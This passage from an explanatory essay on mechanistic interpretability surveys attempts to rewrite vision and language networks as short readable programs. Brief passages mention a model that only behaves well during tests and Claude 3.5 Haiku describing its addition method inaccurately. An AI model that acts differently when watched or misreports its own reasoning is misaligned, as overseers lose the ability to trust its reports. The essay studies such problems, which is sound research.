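The account is short partly because the neurons come in families. A dozen neurons may detect the same shape, each at a different angle, so one rule with the angle as a variable can describe them all. The account may also apply to other networks. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article from the same project, reports neurons of this kind in every vision model examined in detail.

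Curve detectors are only a small part of InceptionV1. The fifth layer has 30 curve-related features, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of a related article. That layer has 480 neurons and the whole network has about 5,800, so these 30 are about 0.5% of the total, though they depend on many neurons in earlier layers.

The project covered more of the network in less depth. Its researchers sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, which is much easier than rebuilding them. Those layers contain about 18% of the network's neurons and roughly a tenth of its weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes one family, which responds where fine detail meets smoother texture, as often happens at the edge of an object. The researchers studied some families for months but many neurons for only a few minutes, and they regarded some families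 as just convenient groupings.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

Rewriting a network one neuron at a time could take very long, so another approach is to simplify how the whole network reaches its decision. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, trained classifiers called BagNets that look at a photograph only through small square patches. Each patch adds evidence for or against every category, and the category with the most evidence wins. The score for category c is

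s_c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · f(p),

where p runs over the N patches, f(p) is a list of 2,048 numbers that a network computes from the patch, and w_c is a list of 2,048 weights for the category. The formula ignores where the patches are. A picture of five loose bicycle wheels would count as better evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

Brendel and Bethge tried patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, in photographs 224 pixels wide. With five guesses allowed per photograph, as in the ImageNet competition, accuracy was 80.5% for 17-pixel patches, about the same as for a single AlexNet network, and 87.6% for 33-pixel patches. The AlexNet entry that won the 2012 competition did better than a single network because it averaged several. Older systems that also counted local features, mostly hand-designed ones, had reached about 75%.

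Brendel and Bethge simplified the rule further by replacing the evidence from each 33-pixel patch with a 1 if it passed a threshold and a 0 if it didn't. With some thresholds, counting these votes kept accuracy within 3 to 4% of the original.

The summing rule makes mistakes easy to trace. One BagNet labelled a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the curved edges of some green cucumber looked like an apple's. BagNets also recognise the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers on a greenish background, since people in the training photographs often hold the fish.

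A person can follow the sum in a minute, but not the function f, which works out what each patch contains. Brendel and Bethge compute f with a network almost the same as ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, except that it takes only the patch as input. Even for patches 9 pixels wide, a table of all its outputs would be impossibly long. Older systems made their patches more readable by sorting them into a vocabulary of typical patches, such as "wheel rim" or "fur". Brendel and Bethge say they could add such a vocabulary but didn't think it would make their models easier to interpret. The category weights alone, 2,048 for each of a thousand categories, would fill about 2,000 of the pages used earlier to compare sizes, at 16 bits per weight.

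So BagNets are a short program that calls a very long one. But they show that a classifier can be fairly accurate without using information about how the parts of an object fit together, which removes one possible reason for an image classifier to be a long program.

Brendel and Bethge also asked whether ordinary classifiers work this way. If they do, covering several distant parts of a picture at once should lower a category's score by the sum of what each part does on its own:

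s(x) − s(x + Σδ_i) = Σ (s(x) − s(x + δ_i)),

where x is the picture and each δ_i covers one part. This is exactly true of a BagNet if the parts are more than one patch apart. It was nearly true of VGG-16, a network from 2014, when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. VGG-16 also still got 79.4% of photographs right, down from 90.1%, after the researchers scrambled their overall shapes and kept their textures. People find many of these pictures hard to recognise.

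But newer and more accurate networks departed further from the rule. Brendel and Bethge used a BagNet with 17-pixel patches to find the most important eighth of each picture, then covered it up. VGG-16's average confidence in its original answer fell to 15%, while the average for ResNet-152, a much deeper network, fell only to 37%. The best BagNet's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with VGG-16's, which leaves over a fifth of the variation unexplained. The readable rule would need a longer residual for the deeper networks.

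### Digit classifiers that people can read from their weights

Ordinary networks are hard to understand from their weights because each neuron applies a function such as ReLU, which makes the effect of one input depend on all the others in complicated ways. A bilinear layer instead multiplies pairs of weighted sums of its input x, computing (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

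Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used the fact that every output of such a layer has the form

score = Σ λ_i (v_i · x)².

Each v_i, called an eigenvector, acts as a template. The network computes how much the picture overlaps with each template, squares the result, multiplies it by a number λ_i (the eigenvalue), and sums over all the templates. This formula is exact, and standard linear algebra gives the templates from the weights without running the network on examples.

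In a network trained on handwritten digits, each digit had 512 templates, but only a few had much effect. Keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two most important positive templates detect the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Some negative templates detect strokes that a 5 shouldn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right. For small pictures of clothes, the templates detect particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

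If five templates per digit are enough, the whole classifier is 50 pictures and a one-line formula. At 8 bits per pixel, the pictures fill about 20 pages. The classifier is like the program that compares a digit with ten average images, except that it has several templates for each digit, and matching some of them counts as evidence against that digit.

Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task from an interpretability competition, where the answer was already known. A classifier has to answer "true" if a picture resembles either one particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image. Researchers who solved the original puzzle needed the training data and a hint about what to look for. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one dominant template, which computes the required similarity. The network squares the picture's overlap with the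 template, so a strong negative overlap counts as much as a strong positive one, and the template detects the negative image too. They couldn't apply the method to the competition's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

These image classifiers have one bilinear layer and handle only digits and clothes. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies a digit classifier with two layers and describes a problem with adding more. The number of first-layer templates grows as the network's width raised to the power of its depth. At a width of 512, there are about 262,000 templates for two layers and 134 million for three. Most of them might be negligible, as most of the 512 were, but someone would have to show that for deeper networks. Photographs are also harder because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame and in any pose, whereas the digits are centred and about the same size.

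### Compact models of neurons in a monkey's brain

Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, so finding them in vision networks wasn't a complete surprise. If neurons in a brain turn out to have short descriptions, that would be some evidence that a readable procedure is enough for sight.

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Benjamin Cowley and colleagues showed photographs to macaque monkeys and recorded neurons in V4, an area about halfway along the route from the first visual area of the cortex to the areas that recognise objects. They trained a large network to predict the neurons' responses. This network beat competing models by more than 30%, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026), where Cowley works. For each neuron, they then trained a smaller network to imitate the large one and repeatedly removed filters (small detectors like those in InceptionV1)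 that made little difference.

The large network had 60 million parameters and each small one about 10,000. That makes the small ones about 6,000 times smaller, although ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* says 5,000 times and the laboratory says about 1,000. KIOS's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) reports that the compact version did "nearly as well", and ScienceBlog reports that it beat every standard network trained on a visual task. The team also showed the monkeys pictures that the compact models predicted would excite particular neurons most. The neurons responded more strongly to these than to 98% of randomly chosen pictures.

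One of the V4 neurons responds to small dots. In its compact model, six filters explain why it prefers small ones. Four detect corner-like curves at the edge of a dot, and two respond to long continuous edges and reduce the output. A small dot activates all four curve filters at once and barely activates the two edge filters. A large dot's curves are too far apart to do this, and its long edges switch the response off. This explanation is short, and it predicts which neurons in earlier areas should feed the dot detector, which experimenters can check.

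In *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) had already tried compressing network models of V4 neurons because models with hundreds of filters were hard to interpret. The newer models each have fewer than 200 filters, which is still a lot to read. At 16 bits per parameter, 10,000 parameters fill ten pages.

At ten pages per neuron, a full account of V4 would still be long. The visual cortex has many millions of neurons, and separate models of only 6,000 of them would contain as many parameters as the large network. The models' first three layers looked nearly identical across neurons, with the same edges, curves and colour contrasts, and only the later layers were specific to each neuron. A combined program could store the common part once, but its length would then depend on the number of different ways to combine the common features, which nobody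 knows. ScienceBlog's report describes scaling up to the full diversity of cortical cells as an open question. A complete list of what each V4 neuron prefers would also leave out how later areas use the signals to recognise a cat.

The six filters could predict well even if the monkey's brain doesn't use them. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues distinguish understanding a model from understanding how its parts correspond to the brain. Compression helps us understand the model. Matching its parts to the brain is a version of the mapping problem that Sutter and colleagues studied in networks, and it is harder in a brain because experimenters can alter and record only a small part of it.

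### How much of a large classifier people can describe

Some neurons in InceptionV1 have no obvious meaning on their own. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers and found that at least some of these neurons contribute to readable features. Adding these features makes the account of early vision more complete but also longer. The autoencoders had twice as many features as there were neurons in the first layer, and eight times as many in the fourth and fifth.

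One way to cover later layers is to isolate everything a classifier needs for one category. Andrade (2025) removed connections from an image network while checking that what remained could still stand in for the full network's output on a given category. These circuits kept 90.9% of the unpruned network's accuracy on this test. Their average sparsity was 45.3%, so about half of the network remained in each one.

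A related conference abstract, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, reports much smaller circuits under a looser requirement. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the original score. In a network of ten million weights, that would be 500,000 weights, or about 500 pages for one category, not counting the positions of the weights. Some pairs of categories shared almost none of their circuits and others shared more than 99%, so it's hard to say how much space a thousand categories would need together.

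At their best, these circuits scored higher than the network they came from, with a median peak of 188% of the original score when about 13% of the connections were left. The researchers suspect that pathways for different categories interfere with one another in the full network, and that removing the other categories' pathways raises the score. If so, the circuits are poor descriptions of the network because they leave out the interference.

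Automatic labels could cover more neurons with less work, but they can easily make the explanation longer than the network it explains. In *Neurons to Words*, Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025) trained language models to turn a digit classifier's activations into phrases such as "1 corner, 1 horizontal, 1 diagonal". They did this only for the first of its three layers. The classifier has about 19,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes, and the smaller of the two language models has 7.3 billion. If we count the language model as part of the explanation, as we would count a mapping, the explanation is nearly 400,000 times as long as the network.

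### Is early vision readable and later vision not?

Early vision is easier to read because it is only a few steps from the pixels and its shapes have exact definitions. Researchers can draw a curve of any angle and radius and predict how a neuron should respond, but they can't generate every possible dog's head from two numbers. The compact brain models show a similar trend. Modelling neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, took as few as five shared filters, compared with about ten for V4 and about sixty for the inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects.

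There is no sharp boundary between readable early layers and unreadable later ones. The fifth layer of InceptionV1 has well-understood curve detectors, but it also has many neurons that respond to a mixture of things and fit no simple description. Some later neurons are quite simple when described in terms of earlier ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues) describes a car detector that looks for windows at the top, a car body in the middle and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which makes it harder to follow from there on.

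Researchers also started with early vision because it was easier, so later layers have few readable accounts partly because fewer people have tried to write them. The studies support only the claim that people can describe some early detectors precisely enough to rebuild them and can follow how a classifier adds up its evidence. They don't establish how long a description of everything in between would be.

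The size of the network sets a limit on that description. At 16 bits per weight, InceptionV1's roughly seven million weights fill about 7,000 pages, or 1.2 pages for each of its 5,800 neurons. A description of the whole network is shorter than the weights only if it averages less than that per neuron, including the residual. If InceptionV1 can be compressed to a tenth of its size, as another ImageNet classifier was, the limit falls to about 240 characters per neuron. A rule that covers a whole family of curve detectors could meet this limit. It is much less clear that the fifth layer's mixed neurons could be described so briefly, and most of the network comes after them.

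## Readable replacements for parts of language models

A component in the middle of a language model is harder to test than a curve detector, which a person can test by drawing a curve. Researchers therefore often have another language model write an explanation of the component, then check the explanation with a replacement test.

### Python for attention heads

An attention head's pattern is a table of how much each word draws from each earlier word, with one row per word and each row adding up to 1. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, write Python functions that produce these tables from the text alone.

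The researchers recorded each head's patterns on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple, AI-written children's stories. They gave Claude a summary of the strongest links and asked for a function that would reproduce them. They then ran the function on other sentences, showed Claude the best and worst results, and asked for one revision. The better version went into a library of 1,664 programs, one for each head in four language models. The library cost about $150 to produce.

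The score for a program is

overlap = Σ min(A_ij, B_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, B_ij),

where A_ij is the head's real attention from word i to word j and B_ij is the program's. For example, if a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first word and 0.3 to the previous one, a program that gives everything to the first word has an overlap of 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Since every row adds up to 1, an overlap of s means that the program puts 2s/(1+s) of the attention in the right place.

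Hayes and colleagues chose the best program in the library for each head. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A head with an overlap of 69% has about 82% of its attention where the program puts it. However, the paper's appendix gives lower means, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, and describes the matches for Llama as generally moderate.

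They then ran the models with programs in place of the real attention patterns, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that splits its probability equally among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10. A 16% rise means that encoding a text using the model takes about 0.21 more bits per token. They measured this on TinyStories, the collection they had also used to write the programs.

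### How much the programs replace

The programs replace only the attention patterns. The heads still use their learned weights to transform the information they move between tokens, and the layers of neurons are unchanged. In GPT-2, about 14 million of the 124 million weights determine the attention patterns, so programs for a quarter of the heads replace about 3% of the model's weights.

Many of the replaced heads also do very little. A head must put its attention somewhere even when it has no useful information to move, and many heads then put most of it on the first token. A program that does the same scores highly, so these heads are among the first to be replaced.

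Hayes and colleagues checked for this by deleting heads in the same order. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did equally well until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Scores on six multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning also held up with 30 to 40% of heads replaced. But deletion did almost as well until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone, so the tests provide little evidence that the programs capture what GPT-2's heads do. Each test also had only 200 questions, so a score can easily be off by three or four points by chance.

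A program can have a high overlap with an attention head and still miss the useful part of what the head does. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token and uses the other 5% to link verbs to their subjects. A program that always picks the first token would have an overlap of about 90% but miss every link between a verb and its subject. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform attention, which are easier to beat than a program that always picks the first token.

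For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. The programs' mean overlap with the heads they were written for was only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama.

This is better news for anyone who wants a short program, because it suggests that a few general patterns fit many heads. Each candidate program Claude wrote was roughly 900 tokens, or about two pages. At that length, separate programs for all 144 heads in GPT-2 would fill fewer than 300 pages, and a library of shared patterns would fill even fewer. The weights that these programs would replace fill about 14,000 pages.

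That count leaves out the code that the programs call. They may use spaCy, a language-processing library with trained components that label parts of speech and work out which words depend on which. Its smallest English model takes up about 12 megabytes, or 6,000 pages. A program of a few lines that calls spaCy gets its grammatical analysis from another network that nobody has explained. This may not affect most of the good matches, since Hayes and colleagues say that many high-scoring programs aren't particularly complex. It matters more in the middle layers of GPT-2, where programs based on grammar are more common.

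### English sentences for neurons

Layers of neurons contain far more of a language model's weights than the attention patterns do. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to describe in English one of these layers from a Pythia model with 160 million weights.

Paulo and Belrose first trained a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the original one but has only a few active features at a time. Theirs had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on each token. For each feature, a language model described in one sentence the pattern in texts where the feature was active. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then used that sentence to rate, from 0 to 10, how active the feature should be on a new text. Paulo and Belrose used these ratings in place of the transcoder's own activations.

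The transcoder alone made Pythia about as bad as a version trained on only a quarter of the data. Replacing all the activations with the ratings made it about as bad as a version trained on 10 to 15% of the data. Deleting the layer's output had almost the same effect, so the sentences preserved hardly any of what the layer does.

The main cause was false alarms. Llama correctly recognised about 80% of the cases in which a feature was inactive, but about 32,700 features are inactive on any token, so it gives some 6,500 false alarms alongside 32 real activations. At 99% accuracy on inactive features there would still be about 320 false alarms, and reducing them to about three would require about 99.99%. A label such as "words about sport" may therefore describe a feature fairly but still be much too vague to replace it.

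Paulo and Belrose removed many false alarms by rescaling the ratings so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, but this also removed many correct activations. The rescaling relied on a limited sample of ratings, and a version fitted more closely to the test data did beat deletion. Paulo and Belrose suggest contrasting each feature with very similar ones to get more detailed explanations. Their result is strong evidence against one-sentence explanations but much weaker evidence against longer ones.

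The rewrite is also longer than the layer. The sentences alone are shorter, and at 100 characters each would fill about 1,600 pages, compared with about 4,700 for the layer's weights. But the transcoder also needs 768 numbers for each feature to turn the activations into the layer's output. These add up to 25 million numbers, more than five times as many as the layer has weights. A model also has to read the sentences, and the one used here was 50 times as large as Pythia.

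### Rules that count words

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, looked for simple rules that give the same predictions as the network, without examining its components. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts whatever most often followed that run in the training data. Nguyen's rules can also skip a token or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed those exact words, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog".

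For each of the transformer's predictions, Nguyen searched several hundred of these rules, covering up to seven tokens of context, for the one that gave the closest prediction. The best rule had the same top choice as the transformer 78% of the time on TinyStories, or 79% with a different measure of closeness, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. After "Roxy loved to", for example, both the transformer and the best rule predict "play", though the story continues with "climb".

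These figures overstate how much the rules explain, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer. With so many rules to choose from, one will often agree by luck. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because nothing in them determines which one applies. A fixed procedure that uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, found in the training data matched only 56.7% of the transformer's top choices.

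A two-part code has to include the bits used to choose a rule. Picking one of Nguyen's 378 rules takes up to 8.6 bits per token. The transformer predicts these stories well enough that specifying the actual next token with its help takes only 1.6 bits on average. Choosing a rule would take fewer bits if a few rules were used most of the time, but a program would still have to predict the choice from the text. The fixed procedure needs no such choice, but its agreement is far below 90%. In the earlier example, even with 90% agreement, the corrections became larger than GPT-2 after a billion words.

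The rules still reveal something about how transformers learn. Early in training, the predictions of Nguyen's transformer moved closer to those of rules that use a few tokens of context. Later they moved away from those rules and kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. Nguyen also trained the model five times on the same data in different orders. Where the five versions agreed, a simple rule usually fitted well, even for runs of words that were rare in training. The other predictions may be partly accidents of training, in which case a short program could never match them exactly. Nguyen doubts that rules about particular words are enough to handle a request such as a rhyming poem about mathematics.

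### Arithmetic by partial rules

A short program can add numbers, but nobody knows whether one can write stories. If language models add with a short program, researchers should be able to find it.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models do arithmetic, mainly a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. When the input is "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the total, are enough to do this well.

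Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, or to a number within a certain range. None of them determines the answer alone. The model outputs 158 because many rules each raise that number's score slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

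They sorted 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation into types of rule and tested the types by switching them off. Accuracy was 95% beforehand. Switching off one type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on calculations where that rule applied, and usually by less on others. Many answers stayed right because other rules still supported them. When the model made mistakes, the neurons that applied pushed the correct answer less strongly. A lack of rules wasn't the cause, since slightly more neurons applied to the calculations it got wrong than to those it got right. A faithful program would therefore need to include how strongly each neuron pushes an answer, as well as the list of rules.

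The rules for addition alone would fill 64 pages at one line per neuron, whereas the program extracted from the small binary-addition network takes eleven lines. A task can therefore have a short program even if a capable network does it with a much longer one, at least when people describe that network neuron by neuron.

The models in this study read each number up to some limit as a single token, rather than as the separate digits that schoolchildren add. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The researchers also chose the types of rule, and could have missed a simpler pattern that connects the rules.

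### Tracing a single answer

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained transcoders to replace every layer of neurons at once, in a small 18-layer research model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones, which shortens the chains of features that a person has to follow.

When 10 million features replaced the small model's neurons, its top choice for the next token matched the original model's half the time. The test included only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so easy words didn't raise the score. The replacement for Haiku used 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

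Small errors in one layer cause larger ones in the next, so the researchers study one prompt at a time and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also keep the original model's attention patterns. These two steps guarantee that the output matches the original's, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show how strongly each active feature affected later features and the final answer. To check a graph, they suppress some features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as expected.

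For 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has two main routes. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other adds the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added final digits of 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but adding 6 and 6 would give a final digit of 2, so the account isn't exact.

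This looks like the bag of heuristics with connections between the rules. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is not the method they had found inside the model. We therefore can't recover a model's algorithm just by asking for it.

A shorter description of the arithmetic may exist. Ameisen and colleagues discuss research by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent a number's size together with its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only this information preserved much of the models' performance. This representation fits a version of the method that adds numbers by adding angles on circles, and the many separate rules could be rough pieces of that method. But some important features in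 Haiku, such as one for sums that start with 95, don't fit on a circle, so the shorter description would need a residual for them.

Haiku also uses its addition features in other contexts. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active in tables of costs and in academic references. When Haiku predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and gets 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is direct evidence that skills can share parts, like subroutines in a program.

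### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study the language model Haiku, and got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even these successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One success was the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku activates features for Texas and then features for Austin, but it also uses a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

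The full graph for a single prompt can have millions of arrows, so researchers remove the less important parts, which leaves a shorter but incomplete graph. The table shows how this worked for one prompt about an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important inputs that come from features in the graph rather than from errors or removed parts.

| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness score |
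|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Increasing the number of nodes from 27 to 55 raises the score by 0.12, but adding another 82 raises it by only 0.13. These nodes explain one word in one text. A list of all 30 million features for Haiku, one per line, would fill 600,000 pages and still not describe how the features interact.

Ameisen and colleagues found that features became narrower as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary doesn't simply add what a smaller one misses. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. People can group related features by hand, but this takes a lot of work and loses detail.

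The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that an induction head found the name by looking for what followed the previous "Aunt". The Python programs for heads cover what the graphs omit, but a program that captures a head's usual attention pattern might still not explain why the head picked out "Sally".

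In the worst cases, the graphs leave the part that matters unexplained. The researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly everything in the graph above the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace why it refused. Even on ordinary prompts, the graphs predict the effects of changing a feature reasonably well one layer later but much less well after many layers.

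Researchers outside Anthropic can now test the method on other models. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released software that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public weights.

### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should stop trying to explain AI models from their smallest parts. They compare the models to complex systems such as the weather, and doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can grasp. They also point out that years of research have produced few practical results. They would rather start from patterns across many neurons that correspond to something people care about, such as honesty, and learn to detect and change those patterns.

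The failure of one-sentence explanations and the large number of features in Haiku both support their doubts about a short account. Their argument is weaker against a long account that is easy to consult.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, moved away from full reverse-engineering in 2025 because it had found partial understanding useful and saw no prospect of eliminating the errors of sparse autoencoders. The team now prefers to choose a specific safety problem, find a task on which researchers can measure progress, and try simple methods first. Under this approach, a detector of dishonest answers could be useful even if most of the model remained unexplained.

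Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the weight-sparse transformer research, defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that a safe model and a model that only behaves well during tests can look the same from outside, and that a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working on the next generation of models. He sees the simpler circuits found in recent years as a sign of progress. However, the clearest of those circuits come from small models trained to be sparse.

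The disagreement continued in 2026. Hayes and colleagues favour the ambitious approach and want to describe whole language models in code. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six reasonable research directions. Like Gao, they think tests of behaviour can miss a deceptive model, but they say it is unclear whether current methods for looking inside models can catch what those tests miss. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

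Optimists and sceptics can both accept the results so far, because they disagree mainly about how much more effort would help. An optimist can argue that one sentence per feature, or one revision per program, is a weak attempt at a hard problem. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic's much more expensive dictionaries brought diminishing returns as they grew. The programs for attention heads would be the cheapest way to test this. They cost $150 for four models, so researchers could afford a hundred times as much revision, concentrate on heads whose deletion substantially harms the model's performance, and check whether the programs improve or just get longer.

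## Whether larger building blocks could make the programs short

Nikankin and colleagues needed thousands of rules, one per neuron, to describe how a language model adds, but a program that can carry a digit takes only eleven lines. Algorithms for vision and language might also look long because researchers explain them in terms of weights, neurons and single features, which may be too small as units. With larger primitives, the same procedure might fit on a few pages. Such primitives would form the "intermediate language" for writing image recognisers that Lillicrap and Kording say nobody has yet.

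A new primitive can't reduce the information that a task requires. The shortest program for a task can already define its own subroutines, and by the invariance theorem, building a subroutine into the language only moves its bits from the program to the interpreter. But nobody has the shortest program for vision, so better primitives could still lead people to shorter programs than the ones they have now. A reader who already understands a primitive can also skip its definition.

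### Libraries that grow by saving space

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that adds primitives to its own programming language. It receives a set of small tasks, each defined by a few examples, and searches for a program that does each one. It then rewrites the programs it has found in many equivalent ways and looks for fragments that recur. A fragment becomes a new routine in the library if this reduces

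length of library + total length of the programs written with it.

Suppose a fragment takes 60 bits to write out and a call to a routine takes 10. Writing the fragment out in n programs takes 60n bits, while defining it once as a routine and calling it n times takes 60 + 10n. The routine wastes 10 bits if only one program uses it and saves 40 if two do. Each routine added to the library also makes every call slightly longer, because the call has to specify one routine out of more, so a rarely used routine may not be worth adding.

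The repeated fragment often becomes visible only after the programs are rewritten. DreamCoder solved "double every number in the list" and "subtract one from every number in the list" with two clumsy programs. It stored the roughly 10^14 ways to rewrite them compactly enough to search in minutes. It found that both programs apply some operation to each item in turn, and it added this as a routine, which programmers call "map".

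DreamCoder builds later routines from earlier ones. It first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, and used that to find the n-th largest. It could then sort a list with a program of five function calls, which takes the n-th largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Written in the original primitives, the program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years. Using the learned routines, DreamCoder found the short version in less than ten minutes.

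About 20 new routines served all 109 training tasks on lists, so skills can share subroutines, at least on tasks like these. The library also helped with new tasks. On 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes each before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another experiment, it learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. It first built routines for vectors and then a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force.

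A reader can expand every routine in such a library into the original primitives, so nothing in it is left unexplained. But Ellis and colleagues chose tasks that suit short programs, and none of those tasks involves finding an object in a photograph. When the task was to copy a tower of toy blocks, DreamCoder received the location of every block along with the picture. A more relevant test would apply the same compression to the thousand functions that Poesia and Sampaio's method produced for recognising digits. If a few dozen shared routines replaced most of that code, it would have run to 600 pages mainly because the primitives were too small.

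### Models of how an image was made

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program that represents a handwritten character by the pen movements that could have produced it. The program can invent a character by choosing a number of strokes, building each stroke from a stock of short movements, and deciding where each one attaches to the strokes before it. It then adds the variation that occurs whenever someone draws the character, and turns the result into an image:

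P(character, drawing, image) = P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing).

To recognise a character, the program searches for strokes that could have produced a single example, then calculates how well the same strokes, allowing for variation, would account for a new image. In one test, it received one example each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to pick the one that matched a new drawing. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best neural network in the study.

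This makes the description of each new character very short. Naming one pen movement from a stock of about a thousand takes 10 bits, so a character with five movements needs about 50 bits, plus some for sizes and positions. A black-and-white image of 105 by 105 pixels takes 11,025 bits. The stock, and the numbers that determine which movements usually go together, came from people's drawings of characters in 30 other alphabets. A fair count of the bits includes both, but anyone can look at a pen movement and see what it is.

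The program is short because the process it imitates is short. DreamCoder did something similar for text when it read strings such as $5.70, $2.80 and $7.60 and inferred a pattern that also produces $2.40. Prices and phone numbers follow simple patterns, but novels don't. A photograph of a cat is the product of anatomy, fur, posture, lighting and a lens. Graphics software has readable code for light and lenses, but someone has to supply the cat's shapes and textures as a table of data. Recognising the cat would then mean searching possible scenes for one that produces the photograph, which is much harder than drawing a known scene.

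### Trained networks as instructions

VisProg and ViperGPT, both from 2023, answer questions about pictures by having a language model write a short program that calls trained vision networks. In one of ViperGPT's examples, the question is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. The program finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the program relies on a trained network to find the muffins and doesn't spell out how to do it.

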